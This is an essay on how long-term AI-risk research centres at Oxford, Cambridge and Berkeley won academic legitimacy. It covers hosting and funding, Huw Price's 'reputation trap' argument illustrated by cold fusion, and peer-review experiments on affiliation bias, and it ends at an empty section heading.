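# How Research Centres on Long-Term AI Risk Gained Legitimacy at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley

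## The four centres and what they needed from a university

Between 2005 and 2016, academics at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley set up four research centres that studied, among other things, whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the earliest, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at Oxford in 2005; it closed in 2024. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) followed at Cambridge in 2012. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which Cambridge leads with partners at three other universities, won its funding in 2015 and opened in 2016. Also in 2016, the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. CFI and CHAI work only on AI, while FHI and CSER also took up other dangers, such as engineered diseases.

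Most academics of the period thought long-term danger from AI too speculative to study, and Huw Price, the Cambridge philosopher who co-founded CSER, has called it a "reputation trap", a subject that researchers avoid for fear of losing their standing. A philosopher with a secure job could still write about it in their spare time, but the founders needed a university to host them so that they could hire a team and keep it together for years.

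### Existential risk and long-term AI risk

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose most of its long-term potential. The second part covers disasters that leave survivors, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI from its early years, included both parts of this definition in his history of the institute (Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, did the same in an interview for Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, giving the example of an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

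Usage at Cambridge has varied. The definition in the University of Cambridge's *The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* covers only threats to the existence of the whole species. By 2019, CSER's *Six Month Report* described the centre's subject as risks of "civilizational collapse or human extinction", which is looser because a civilisation might collapse and later recover. This wording can include dangers, such as extreme climate change, that few people expect to kill everyone.

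Long-term AI risk is the possibility that future AI systems, far more capable than those of the 2010s, could cause a catastrophe. CHAI's *About* page argues that if AI researchers keep succeeding at building machines that achieve objectives, they will probably end up with machines that outdo humans at a wide range of them. It adds that people cannot predict in detail what solutions such machines will find, and that some of those solutions may do irreversible harm. CHAI calls this the problem of control.

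Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, used social media feeds to show how the harm could arise. A company wants people to enjoy its service, but enjoyment is hard to measure, so it instructs the software to maximise "engagement", such as clicks and time spent. The software tries out posts, records which ones hold attention, and serves more of the same. If posts that make users angry hold their attention, users see more of them. The company didn't intend to make users angry, but it left everything else it cared about out of the objective. Russell also blamed these systems for a drift towards political extremes. He offered no evidence for that claim in the paper, but the example doesn't depend on it. A more capable system with the same objective would do more damage, because it would find more ways to increase engagement, including ways its designers had never considered.

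This argument doesn't require the machine to be hostile. When the University of Cambridge announced the plan for CSER in 2012, Price made that point with the example of gorillas, which humans are driving towards extinction without ill will, by arranging the environment to suit themselves. He conceded that nobody could predict such an outcome for AI with certainty, but argued that the uncertainty was a reason to investigate. That is a reasonable argument for research but an awkward one to bring to a university, where people usually ask what data a new field has and which discipline will check its results.

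### The centres and their hosts

Each of the four centres had a host rather than being a department itself. A host is the department, faculty or institute that employs a centre's staff, holds its money and approves its appointments, or does at least some of these things.

| Centre | Year | University | Host | Founder or director | First major funder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FHI | 2005 (closed 2024) | Oxford | Faculty of Philosophy; also part of the Oxford Martin School | Nick Bostrom | James Martin, through the Oxford Martin School |
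| CSER | 2012 | Cambridge | CRASSH, a humanities and social science research centre; now the Institute for Technology and Humanity | Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn | Jaan Tallinn |
| CFI | Funded 2015, opened 2016 | Cambridge, with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley | Set up with support from CRASSH; now the Institute for Technology and Humanity | Huw Price | Leverhulme Trust |
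| CHAI | 2016 | Berkeley | Berkeley AI Research Lab | Stuart Russell | Open Philanthropy |

The sums differed a good deal. James Martin, a writer on computing who became a major donor to Oxford, gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, by Sandberg's figures. CFI's core grant was £10 million over ten years, according to Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years for CHAI. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for CSER's first activities himself.

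The host column's entry for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) needs some explanation. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) described the School as FHI's "parent organisation", while FHI's closing statement named the Faculty of Philosophy as its organisational home. Both descriptions are fair. The School had funded and promoted the work, but the Faculty managed the accounts and staffing, and the Faculty's decisions ultimately determined whether FHI could continue.

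### What a university supplies, and who decides

A research centre usually has no legal existence apart from its university, so it cannot employ anyone or sign a grant agreement in its own name. Authority is split between several levels, and the details differ between the three universities. Roughly, a head of department (a chair, in American usage) deals with rooms, duties and requests to hire. A faculty board, mostly permanent academics, settles policy on posts and students. The central administration sets the employment rules, accepts grants and signs contracts. A centre's director has to persuade people at each level, and any of them can cause delays.

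The centres' first need was paid posts for their researchers. FHI hired most of its people for two or three years at a time. Sandberg explains that dismissing anyone at Oxford was "basically impossible", so fixed terms let the institute take a chance on unusual candidates. It offered perhaps 30 per cent of them an extension. The director could choose whom he wanted to keep, but the Faculty controlled the contracts. The Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

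A centre also relies on its university to hold grants. Foundations and public research councils generally pay an institution with auditors and a finance office, which then passes the money on. Open Philanthropy therefore made its grant to UC Berkeley to support a centre under Russell. At Oxford, the money also had to pass through the Faculty. Sandberg describes a small grant that the funder and the University had both approved, but that FHI could not spend until the Faculty released it into an account. He writes as an insider and warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, so his complaints about delay call for some caution, but there is less reason to doubt the sequence of approvals.

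Doctoral students join a centre through a department. In CHAI's *Our People*, Emma Pierson, a Berkeley computer scientist affiliated with CHAI, tells prospective students to apply to Berkeley and mention her name. CHAI does not admit students itself, though it had about 25 doctoral students by 2020. From 2018, FHI offered scholarships to students whom other parts of Oxford had already accepted, in subjects as different as law and zoology. In both cases, departments in established disciplines decided who could start a doctorate and awarded the degree.

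Academic staff can put their university's name on their publications, and no committee decides whether a paper on superintelligence may carry Oxford's name, so the university makes the real decision earlier, when it appoints the researcher. The university can also claim the work as its own. Oxford's online archive gives the Philosophy Faculty and the Humanities Division as the author's affiliation for the Future of Humanity Institute's final report (2024). Cambridge went further in the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise that grades research at British universities and helps determine their public funding. The university entered *Existential Risk*, a case study of CSER's influence, under philosophy, although the staff named in it include an economist and CSER then belonged to CRASSH.

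Colleagues influenced the centres most directly through appointment panels, which choose among the candidates and normally include academics from outside the group that is hiring. In its first years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg recalls that their choice of recruits had to make sense to the outside faculty members on the panels, and that the staff felt strong pressure to write "academically legible" papers, which established disciplines could recognise and assess by their usual standards. Having to satisfy the panels made it hard to appoint someone with good ideas about AI but no conventional publications. It also meant that everyone appointed had satisfied philosophers with no stake in FHI's programme.

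### Temporary money and permanent posts

Tuition fees, endowments and public funding pay for a department's permanent posts, and when a professor retires the department usually argues for a replacement. A centre that depends on grants, by contrast, has an end date, which its staff spend part of each year trying to postpone. Oxford initially set up FHI for three years. Between 2005 and 2016 it drew about 60 per cent of its income from the Martin School, 20 per cent from the insurer Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. Amlin's share paid for research on risk models in insurance, which Sandberg considered useful but "not a natural fit".

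CSER started with even less. Its founders announced it in November 2012 with no premises and no long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a 2013 post. Tallinn's donation paid for lectures, workshops, grant-writing and part of the time of an acting manager on loan from FHI. CSER reported that two more private sponsors then added to it. In January 2013 Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta applied to the European Research Council for a five-year programme. They had to rely on their own standing because the centre had no record. Among the CSER researchers named in Cambridge's 2021 case study, the earliest research associate started in September 2015, almost three years after the announcement. Even the director's job has depended on a donor. According to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* grant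 record, the institute's money pays for a full five-year term from July 2023.

CHAI's grant was large by these standards, but it averaged only about $1.1 million a year. Russell had estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later on. He and his co-investigators already held professorships at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, so they would have kept their jobs and gone on supervising students if the gifts had stopped. Price also had a Cambridge chair that did not depend on CSER or CFI. Most of FHI's researchers had nothing comparable to fall back on, so the Faculty's goodwill mattered more to them than it did to Russell.

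### Legitimacy and its three audiences

Legitimacy, for these centres, means acceptance that their subject belongs in a university. Academic colleagues, university administrators and outsiders such as funders, journalists and governments judge this separately and can disagree. Support from outsiders did not make FHI secure at Oxford. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Much of the money went unspent because the faculty lacked the staff to process new appointments and later stopped them. During this freeze, a British prime minister quoted *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by FHI's Toby Ord, to the United Nations General Assembly.

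The evidence on whether colleagues accepted the centres comes from publications and surveys. FHI produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, but Sandberg admits that the staff wrote some of them to satisfy grants on less relevant topics, so the total is better evidence that journals accepted the researchers than that they accepted existential risk as a subject. CHAI's members sent most of their papers to the most selective mainstream AI conferences, and Russell believed that this had helped make AI safety respectable. He may well be right, but a reviewer who accepts a paper on how a robot should infer human preferences has judged its mathematics and need not hold any view about human extinction. Surveys are more direct evidence, since researchers can say in them whether they think the danger is real and worth working on, though the results depend heavily on who replies.

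Administrators show that they accept a centre by giving it posts, space and permission to hire. Cambridge gave a fairly clear sign of acceptance in 2023, when it brought CSER, CFI and a third centre together in the new Institute for Technology and Humanity. A refusal is harder to interpret, since a faculty office may block an appointment because it disapproves of the subject or because it has too few staff to handle the paperwork.

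Grants and invitations to advise are the signs of legitimacy with outsiders. Tallinn was funding a centre he had helped to found, and Open Philanthropy had already made risks from advanced AI one of its priorities. The Leverhulme Trust supports research across the disciplines and had no such commitment, so its £10 million is better evidence that the subject had won over people who were not already convinced. Government money came late to CHAI, which held its first government-funded workshop in October 2022 (Russell, 2023, *Progress Report*). Invitations came from parliaments and ministries. At least eight FHI staff spoke to the UK parliament, and the British Foreign Office consulted Russell on existential risk from AI in January 2023.

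When Open Philanthropy made the CHAI grant, it did not assume that the money would bring academic respect. It recorded a forecast of a 50 per cent chance that in two years the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field, in the opinion of at least one of the funder's technical advisers.

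## Why academics avoided speculative risks

In the spring of 2012, while planning CSER with the astronomer Martin Rees, Price remarked that some of the issues they wanted to study had a poor reputation and seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project mattered, since a serious danger might go unstudied because of its reputation. Price (2022) recalls in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that from then on they thought of CSER as a "reputational counterweight". Cambridge and the centre's supporters were well respected, and the founders meant to use that standing to help make neglected fringe issues more respectable. Price said much the same in public when the University of Cambridge announced the plan that November.

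The founders also made reputation a subject of research, the theme of one of the five subprojects in the programme that the Templeton World Charity Foundation agreed to fund in 2015. Two years later CSER held a workshop at Trinity College, Cambridge, for philosophers of science and researchers it called its "mavericks", who described their experience of working on AI risk, nanotechnology, geoengineering and cold fusion. Price, who had followed cold fusion since 2011, used it as his main example of how a subject becomes taboo.

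### How the reputation trap works

A reputation trap starts when a subject gets a bad name. In March 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at a University of Utah press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, in a tabletop cell at around room temperature. If they were right, the world had a new source of cheap, clean energy. Many laboratories tried to get the same result, and most failed. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026), a history that Price wrote with two researchers in the field, says that within months most scientists thought the claim disreputable as well as false.

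Careful researchers avoid a field with a bad reputation, because the reputation spreads to anyone who shows an interest. In 2009 the American programme *60 Minutes* sent Rob Duncan, a specialist in measuring energy and a vice chancellor of the University of Missouri, to inspect an Israeli laboratory that claimed success with cold fusion. Duncan expected to find nothing, but after checking the measurements he said on air that the extra heat looked real. By his account, an angry professor from an Ivy League university then contacted him, refused to go through the data with him and called people like him charlatans. A researcher in a less senior post would have had good reason to decline the invitation.

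When academics avoid a subject, they leave it to people with little to lose. David Goodstein, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology with friends on both sides of the cold fusion dispute, described this happening in that field in 1994. Refereed journals almost never published cold fusion papers, so the work missed the usual outside criticism. Researchers in the field felt besieged and avoided criticising one another for fear of helping their opponents. Crackpots flourished, which made life harder for the serious experimenters who remained.

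Finally, the low standing of those who remain in a dismissed field seems to confirm the original verdict. Goodstein saw this in Rome in December 1993, when his friend Francesco Scaramuzzi told the university's physicists that new experiments had answered the main technical objections to cold fusion. The senior professors listened politely and left. Goodstein thought they were merely sad that such a fine scientist had not given up his obsession. Price calls the reasoning circular, since scientists ignore new results because they "know" that cold fusion is pseudoscience, and they know this because the attempts of 1989 failed.

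However, a subject that deserves its bad reputation will go through the same stages. Astrology, for example, also has few careful researchers left. Being in the trap is therefore no evidence that an idea has merit, and Price doesn't claim it is. He accepts that bad reputations are usually useful because they keep scientists away from unpromising subjects.

Long-term AI risk got its bad name because it sounded like a science-fiction film, not because experiments had failed. The machines in question did not exist, so there was nothing to experiment on. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics collected the headlines that greeted CSER, among them "'Terminator centre' to open at Cambridge University", and noted that the pictures were invariably of red-eyed robot heads. Scientists could be ruder than newspapers about talk of doomsday. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle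 accelerator near Geneva, Brian Cox of the University of Manchester blamed fears that it would destroy the Earth on "a small group of nutters", a remark quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Anyone who thinks the Large Hadron Collider will destroy the world*. An academic considering work on superintelligence could expect similar ridicule from some colleagues.

### The argument from unequal costs

Price thinks that this caution, sensible in most of science, is dangerous when the subject is a possible catastrophe. His argument runs roughly as follows:

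1. A catastrophe caused by a new technology would be novel and rare. There will be little data on it beforehand, so anyone who studies it has to speculate.
2. Scientists penalise speculation and unconventional views. Usually this does limited harm, because good ideas win acceptance in the end.
3. With a catastrophic risk, "in the end" may be too late. Wrongly dismissing a real danger (a false negative) would cost far more than investigating an imaginary one (a false positive).
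4. Where a false negative would cost much more than a false positive, people should need less evidence before they take a claim seriously.
5. So for risks of this kind, the usual penalty for unconventional views is too high.

The claim that slow acceptance usually does limited harm has exceptions even in ordinary medicine. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were ridiculed for saying that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, a discovery that eventually won them a Nobel Prize. Patients would presumably have had better treatment sooner if doctors had listened. Price asks how much harm the delay would have done if the two had instead found an unnoticed route to a pandemic.

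Price relies on the familiar principle that the standard of evidence should depend on how harmful an error would be. Price takes this statement of it from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who spoke at the 2017 workshop and uses hospitals and courts as her examples. Emergency doctors treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack is worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite kind of error, letting some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Few people would object to either practice, and this is probably the most secure part of the argument.

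An example with invented numbers shows how the penalty can deter worthwhile research. Suppose a suspected danger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real and would do £1 trillion of harm if it were. A £10 million research programme would have a 1 in 10 chance of preventing that harm. The expected benefit is 0.001 × 0.1 × £1 trillion, or £100 million, which is ten times the cost. Society should pay for the programme even though it will almost certainly find nothing.

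Suppose a young scientist is deciding whether to study a danger that has a one in 1,000 chance of being real. If it is imaginary, the damage to her reputation will cost her £200,000 in lifetime earnings. If it is real, she will gain £2 million in prizes and better jobs. Her expected loss is £197,800, so she sensibly refuses. Without the penalty from her colleagues, she could expect to gain £2,000. A university can remove part of that penalty by giving her a salaried post in a respectable institute, which is roughly what CSER's founders hoped to do.

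The example depends heavily on the 1 in 10 chance that research would help, and high stakes don't make a problem easier to work on. If nobody understands a danger well enough to prevent it, that chance might be 1 in 1,000, and the expected benefit would fall to £1 million, a tenth of the programme's cost.

Price's argument also depends on false alarms doing little harm. He told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century between zero and 10 per cent, "at a rough guess", adding that he was a philosopher and no expert. Since AI specialists disagreed about how soon very capable machines would arrive, he thought it sensible to prepare for the earlier dates and accept that the preparation might prove unnecessary. Paying a few dozen researchers would cost little, but holding back AI would also hold back the better drugs and longer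 lives that Price himself expected from it. He counts missed benefits as harmful errors too, and gives the example of hungry sailors who sail past an island. His argument therefore makes a much better case for research than for restrictions on AI.

### Cold fusion as the model case

Price set out the comparison for a general audience in the magazine *Aeon* in 2015. Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist, soon attacked it on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015). Coyne thought that scientists had dismissed cold fusion for good reasons. They had rushed to repeat the experiment and failed, theory was against it, and nobody had detected the gamma rays that fusion should give off. He also did not believe that concern for their reputations would keep researchers away, since the first person to confirm cold fusion would win a Nobel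 Prize. He disliked Price's allusion to Galileo because cranks far outnumber neglected geniuses.

The Nobel Prize is a weak incentive for speculative research because, as with the young scientist above, a large reward counts for little when the chance of winning it is tiny and the penalty for failure is nearly certain. The incentive is weaker still for work on catastrophic risks, since a researcher who helps to prevent a disaster may have nothing to show for it.

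The failed replications are a more serious objection. Messinger and colleagues reply that most of the early attempts were not replications, because Fleischmann and Pons had not published enough detail for anyone to repeat their experiment. Fleischmann and Pons said they found extra heat in only 10 to 20 per cent of the palladium electrodes they tested. A well-known team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested only one electrode, so even if the effect were real, the team would have had an 80 to 90 per cent chance of finding nothing.

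This is a fair criticism of the MIT test, but anyone can use the same excuse indefinitely. Norman Ramsey, the Nobel laureate who co-chaired the US Department of Energy's 1989 review, pointed out that believers could discount any good experiment that found nothing as "merely not working for unknown reasons". Google later paid about 30 researchers to look again. In 2019 they reported no evidence of cold fusion, though they said they had not managed to create the conditions it supposedly needs. Messinger and colleagues don't count this work as true replication either.

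Coyne was right about Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working reactor and who featured prominently in Price's essay. Citing the physicist Ethan Siegel, Coyne pointed out that Rossi himself had put in and taken out the fuel during a supposedly independent test. Price had bet several critics that either Rossi or a second inventor would produce fairly convincing evidence within three years. By March 2019 he had given up on Rossi and acknowledged signs of dishonesty, but he still thought it much more likely than not that the second inventor's device worked. The three physicists who judged the bets ruled against him on both, though they had more sympathy for his view that the field was worth investigating. The episode still suggests that false positives do more harm than Price allowed, because a fraud can easily find an audience in a subject that few careful people will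 study.

In their history of cold fusion, Messinger and colleagues are nearly certain that the critics of 1989 were hasty and ignored the consequences of being wrong. They think it highly probable that the critics dismissed some interesting science, and see a significant chance that the critics dismissed a useful technology. The charge of haste holds up well even if cold fusion isn't real. The 1989 review assessed whether there was convincing evidence for a useful source of energy, and its report doesn't discuss the consequences of a mistaken dismissal. The scientific claims need more caution, because Messinger and Metzler belong to an MIT team with US government funding for cold fusion research, which they disclose, and because nobody had released a working reactor when they wrote.

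Cold fusion also offers some evidence that a scientist's reputation alone is not enough to make a disreputable subject respectable. Julian Schwinger, a Nobel laureate in physics, took it up in 1989. He left open whether Fleischmann and Pons were right and asked what mechanism could produce the effect they reported. A leading journal's referees treated his paper with what he called contempt, and he resigned from the American Physical Society. Google, which brought money, a team and a paper in *Nature*, had more success. When the European Union gave almost €4 million to a cold fusion project in 2020, its public description of the grant cited Google's work.

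### Which subjects deserve a centre

A more general objection is that the argument seems to justify research on any idea, however silly, if enough is at stake. With the invented figures above, the research programme breaks even if the danger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real. If somebody claims that the harm would be a thousand times greater, the break-even chance drops to 1 in 10 million. An advocate can defend almost any far-fetched worry this way, and human extinction is about as large a harm as anyone can claim.

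Price asked whether science could avoid harmful reputation traps without "opening the floodgates", and answered that he wasn't sure. One remedy is to set a minimum probability for taking an idea seriously. For cold fusion he proposed 5 per cent, which he considered generous to his critics. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in every 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from AI that could threaten the species. The two figures differ by a factor of 500,000. Giant asteroids would fail a 5 per cent test, and AI might too, on Price's own rough guess. Almost anything would pass a test of 1 in 10 million, and nobody can estimate so small a probability for a technology that does not yet exist.

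Price also recommends listening to experts, citing the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals warned against launching in freezing weather, their managers overruled them, and seven people died. On AI, he points to Russell and other leading scientists who have warned of the danger. Expert warnings are a better filter than the size of the stakes, since most far-fetched ideas have no experts behind them. But this filter relies on reputation, and a subject deep in the trap has few reputable experts left to speak for it. It also gives no clear answer when experts disagree, as Price accepts they do about AI. He responds that those who want to dismiss the danger must meet a much higher standard of proof. He criticised the editors of *Nature* on this ground in 2023, after they called talk of existential risk from AI "fearmongering".

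CSER's founders had a more practical answer, which was to look at many neglected risks and work out which ones could safely remain neglected. Price's argument supports this kind of brief first look, which might take one researcher a few months. It does not show which subjects deserve a centre that costs millions of pounds and lasts for years. To decide that, a university would also want a believable account of how the harm could happen and some way to tell good work from bad. Long-term AI risk had a believable account, that machines could pursue badly chosen objectives. But in 2012 the field had few results to check and few qualified referees, so anyone judging a proposal had to rely a good deal on the reputations of the people behind it.

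## What the names of Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley added

People often judge researchers by the university that employs them. Of the four centres, FHI best shows how much this helped, because no eminent scientist or professor of AI had vouched for it when it opened at Oxford in 2005. CSER and CHAI, by contrast, each had a famous scientist among their founders.

### How FHI began

Nick Bostrom came from a movement with little academic standing. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, whose members hoped to use technology to lengthen life and improve the human body and mind. By 2001 he was writing about existential risks from nanotechnology and machine intelligence. He also had postgraduate degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience, and by 2003 he was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, as the journalist Tom Ough recounts in *The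 Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025).

A postdoctoral fellowship is a junior and temporary post, but it gave Bostrom access to Oxford's development office, which raises money from donors. Through Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, he learned that James Martin was planning to pay for research on the future. Bostrom took his case to the development office. Someone with the same ideas but no university post would have had no such office to approach. According to FHI lore, the University sat Bostrom and Martin together at a dinner, and Martin was "blown away". Ough treats the story with some caution, since Martin died in 2013 and Bostrom can't recall which dinner happened when. Bostrom also says there was no single turning point.

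Martin had studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and made his fortune lecturing, writing and consulting on computing. Guinnessy (2005), in *Oxford tackles the future*, put his June 2005 gift at £60 million, while later accounts say more than £70 million. It was the largest gift in the University's history, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin*. The University invested the money to give the new school about £3 million a year for research, according to The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems*. FHI's £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 was roughly £200,000 a year, or about a fifteenth of that income. At first, FHI's funding was enough to employ a few people for three years.

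Most of the school's subjects, such as climate change, ageing populations, inequality and epidemics, were ones few academics would object to. Martin spoke of problems that "could threaten the future of humanity itself", which covered Bostrom's interests too. Existential risk therefore reached Oxford as a small part of a respectable programme, and the University never had to decide whether the subject deserved £60 million. Martin also argued for FHI whenever he visited. He was not a professor, but Oxford had good reason to listen to its largest donor, so FHI did not rely on the University's name alone.

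### The early work and who paid for it

FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, a study of human enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. For the project, FHI worked with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, with which it shared offices, on ways to improve cognitive abilities such as memory and attention. Sandberg says that FHI's staff delivered what the EU had paid for while protecting some time for the questions that interested them more.

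This arrangement helps explain how a director and three salaried researchers produced so much. Besides the 40 journal papers, FHI counted 43 other articles and book chapters and five books by July 2007. Philosophers already debated the ethics of enhancement, so the staff could build a publication record without having to convince referees of anything about superintelligence. AI became a major focus only after 2009, when Bostrom started a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, when it had been at Oxford for more than five years.

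The Martin School renewed its support with £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, and Amlin paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016. These sums fit Sandberg's breakdown of FHI's early income, which attributes 60% to the School, 20% to Amlin and 20% to private donors. The breakdown omits the EU's money and the $1.8 million that FHI researchers won from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, so the School's true share must have been below 60%.

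Even so, Oxford's name did not bring FHI much mainstream grant money for existential risk in these years. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer subjects that already have prestige, a track record and a place in some discipline, and FHI had none of these at the beginning.

### Journalists, governments and recruits

Oxford's name was more useful with journalists. British tabloids liked to put it in headlines, usually with "boffin", slang for a scientist. One headline had an "Oxford boffin" warning that AI could end the species, and another an "Oxford prof" ranking rogue robots above Covid-19. Sandberg says that FHI never had trouble getting attention and often worried about getting too much. The attention did not always bring respect, and the tabloids reported FHI's work on extraterrestrial life as a story about robot aliens in hibernation.

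More serious coverage came after 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which had grown out of his chapter on AI. In 2015 the *New Yorker* ran a long profile of him that described FHI's office as "part physics lab, part college dorm room", a line Ough quotes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. That October Bostrom spoke at the United Nations. Sandberg describes this as an invitation to address the General Assembly, while Ough describes it as a briefing to a committee. Elon Musk and Bill Gates had already praised the book by then, so it's hard to say how much Oxford's name mattered to the UN. It's also hard to say how much it mattered for the invitations to the British parliament, since FHI's staff did more policy work as their reputations grew.

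FHI's conferences are slightly better evidence, because several took place before the book made Bostrom famous. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke at one in January 2011. Stuart Russell gave the keynote at another in September 2013, three years before he founded CHAI. Neither man's reasons for coming are on record, but a small institute with an unpopular subject could evidently bring leading AI researchers to Oxford.

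People also took jobs at FHI on poor terms. Contracts were temporary, the office building was ugly, and university pay scales kept administrators' salaries low. Bostrom remembers a Yale law graduate who started as an unpaid intern doing office chores and later became a junior administrator. Some recruits would probably have come wherever FHI was based, since it offered them interesting colleagues, no compulsory teaching and work they thought unusually important.

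When relations with the Faculty broke down, FHI's staff considered leaving the University, but Ough reports that they were reluctant because they valued their association with Oxford. They were reluctant even though they were losing staff and money by staying. FHI's AI governance team did leave, becoming an independent organisation in 2021, and has done well since. But its members had already worked under Oxford's name for up to four years, so their success doesn't show that they could have started without it.

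In a 2018 poem, Bostrom wrote that FHI's "unusual proclivities" were "shielded from ridicule" at Oxford, a place where people still wore mortar boards.

### Eliezer Yudkowsky outside the universities

Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on the same danger outside a university. He left high school to teach himself, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It later moved to the city of Berkeley but has never been part of the university there. Yudkowsky and Bostrom knew each other from the Extropians mailing list, an online transhumanist community that Sandberg also joined.

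FHI gave Yudkowsky several ways into academic life. He spoke at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and he and Bostrom wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI for a Cambridge University Press handbook. Ough saw their collaboration as a symbol of the arrival of Yudkowsky's ideas in academia. Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and AI won a large following online, but this could not give him a doctorate or a seat on an appointment panel, and it counted for little with people who judge work by where it appears.

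The comparison is suggestive, but the two men differed in much more than their employers. Bostrom had published in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, a well-regarded journal, before FHI existed. Yudkowsky had no degree, and Ough describes him as brilliant but disagreeable, with a habit of brutal put-downs. Academics might have received him coolly even if he had worked at Oxford. To isolate the effect of a university's name, someone would have to show reviewers the same work with and without the name.

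### Experiments on affiliation

Several researchers have done this with conference papers. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin ran the experiment reported in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017) at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They split the reviewers at random into two equal groups. One group could see the authors' names and institutions (single-blind review) and the other could not (double-blind review). The conference considered 500 papers, and nearly all had two reviewers from each group. The papers carried no names, so the first group saw the names only in the reviewing software.

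The researchers then asked what made a reviewer who could see the names more likely to recommend a paper. They controlled for the paper's quality, using the double-blind reviewers' scores as the measure.

| Author information | Definition | Odds of a favourable review multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top university | Among the world's top 50 for computer science | 1.58 |
| Famous author | At least 100 publications, including three at earlier meetings of this conference | 1.63 |
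| Top company | Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 2.10 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a paper from an obscure university has a 25 per cent chance of a favourable review, its odds are 1 to 3, and multiplying them by 1.58 raises the chance to about 35 per cent. The estimate of 1.58 is imprecise, with a confidence interval of about 1.1 to 2.3. Because the calculation included both famous authors and top universities, it also suggests that a university's name helps even when a paper has no famous author, which was roughly FHI's position in 2005.

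One weakness of the experiment is that reviewers chose which papers to bid for. Those who could see names bid for about 20 papers each, compared with 25 for those who could not, and they favoured papers from top universities and companies. Some may have picked a paper because they knew and liked the author's earlier work. The experiment also ended before the conference decided which papers to accept.

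Haruka Uchida avoided the bidding problem in a newer experiment, described in CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025). At a computational neuroscience conference, Uchida randomly assigned 657 submissions among 245 reviewers, so that two reviewers saw each submission with names and two without. Applicants from the top 20 universities scored higher when reviewers could see their names, and the gap shrank when names were hidden. Uchida followed the submissions for five years and found that scores given without names predicted citations and publication as well as scores given with them. The advantage of top universities looked like a plain preference for them, since reviewers' beliefs about quality did not explain it.

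Other studies found weaker effects. Tomkins and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the economist Rebecca Blank, who randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* and found that hiding names made no significant difference to authors from the top institutions. A 2021 study across several disciplines, *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, reached roughly the conclusion in its title. Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, compared the two systems on 530 conference submissions. Only 40 per cent of the top-rated submissions were the same under both, and ordinary disagreement between reviewers was the largest effect they found. Affiliation with a famous university probably helps on average in some fields, but luck often matters more to a particular paper.

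These experiments are weak evidence about the four centres. The reviewers were scoring ordinary papers in accepted fields, whereas the centres needed people to accept an unusual subject. A famous name might matter more for such a subject, because people have less else to judge it by. It might also matter less, as when Julian Schwinger's Nobel Prize failed to get cold fusion a fair hearing. The experiments also did not test effects on hiring, donations or invitations from governments. Their results may not even apply to FHI's early papers, since journals in the humanities and social sciences more often hide authors' names from referees.

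### What Cambridge and Berkeley signalled

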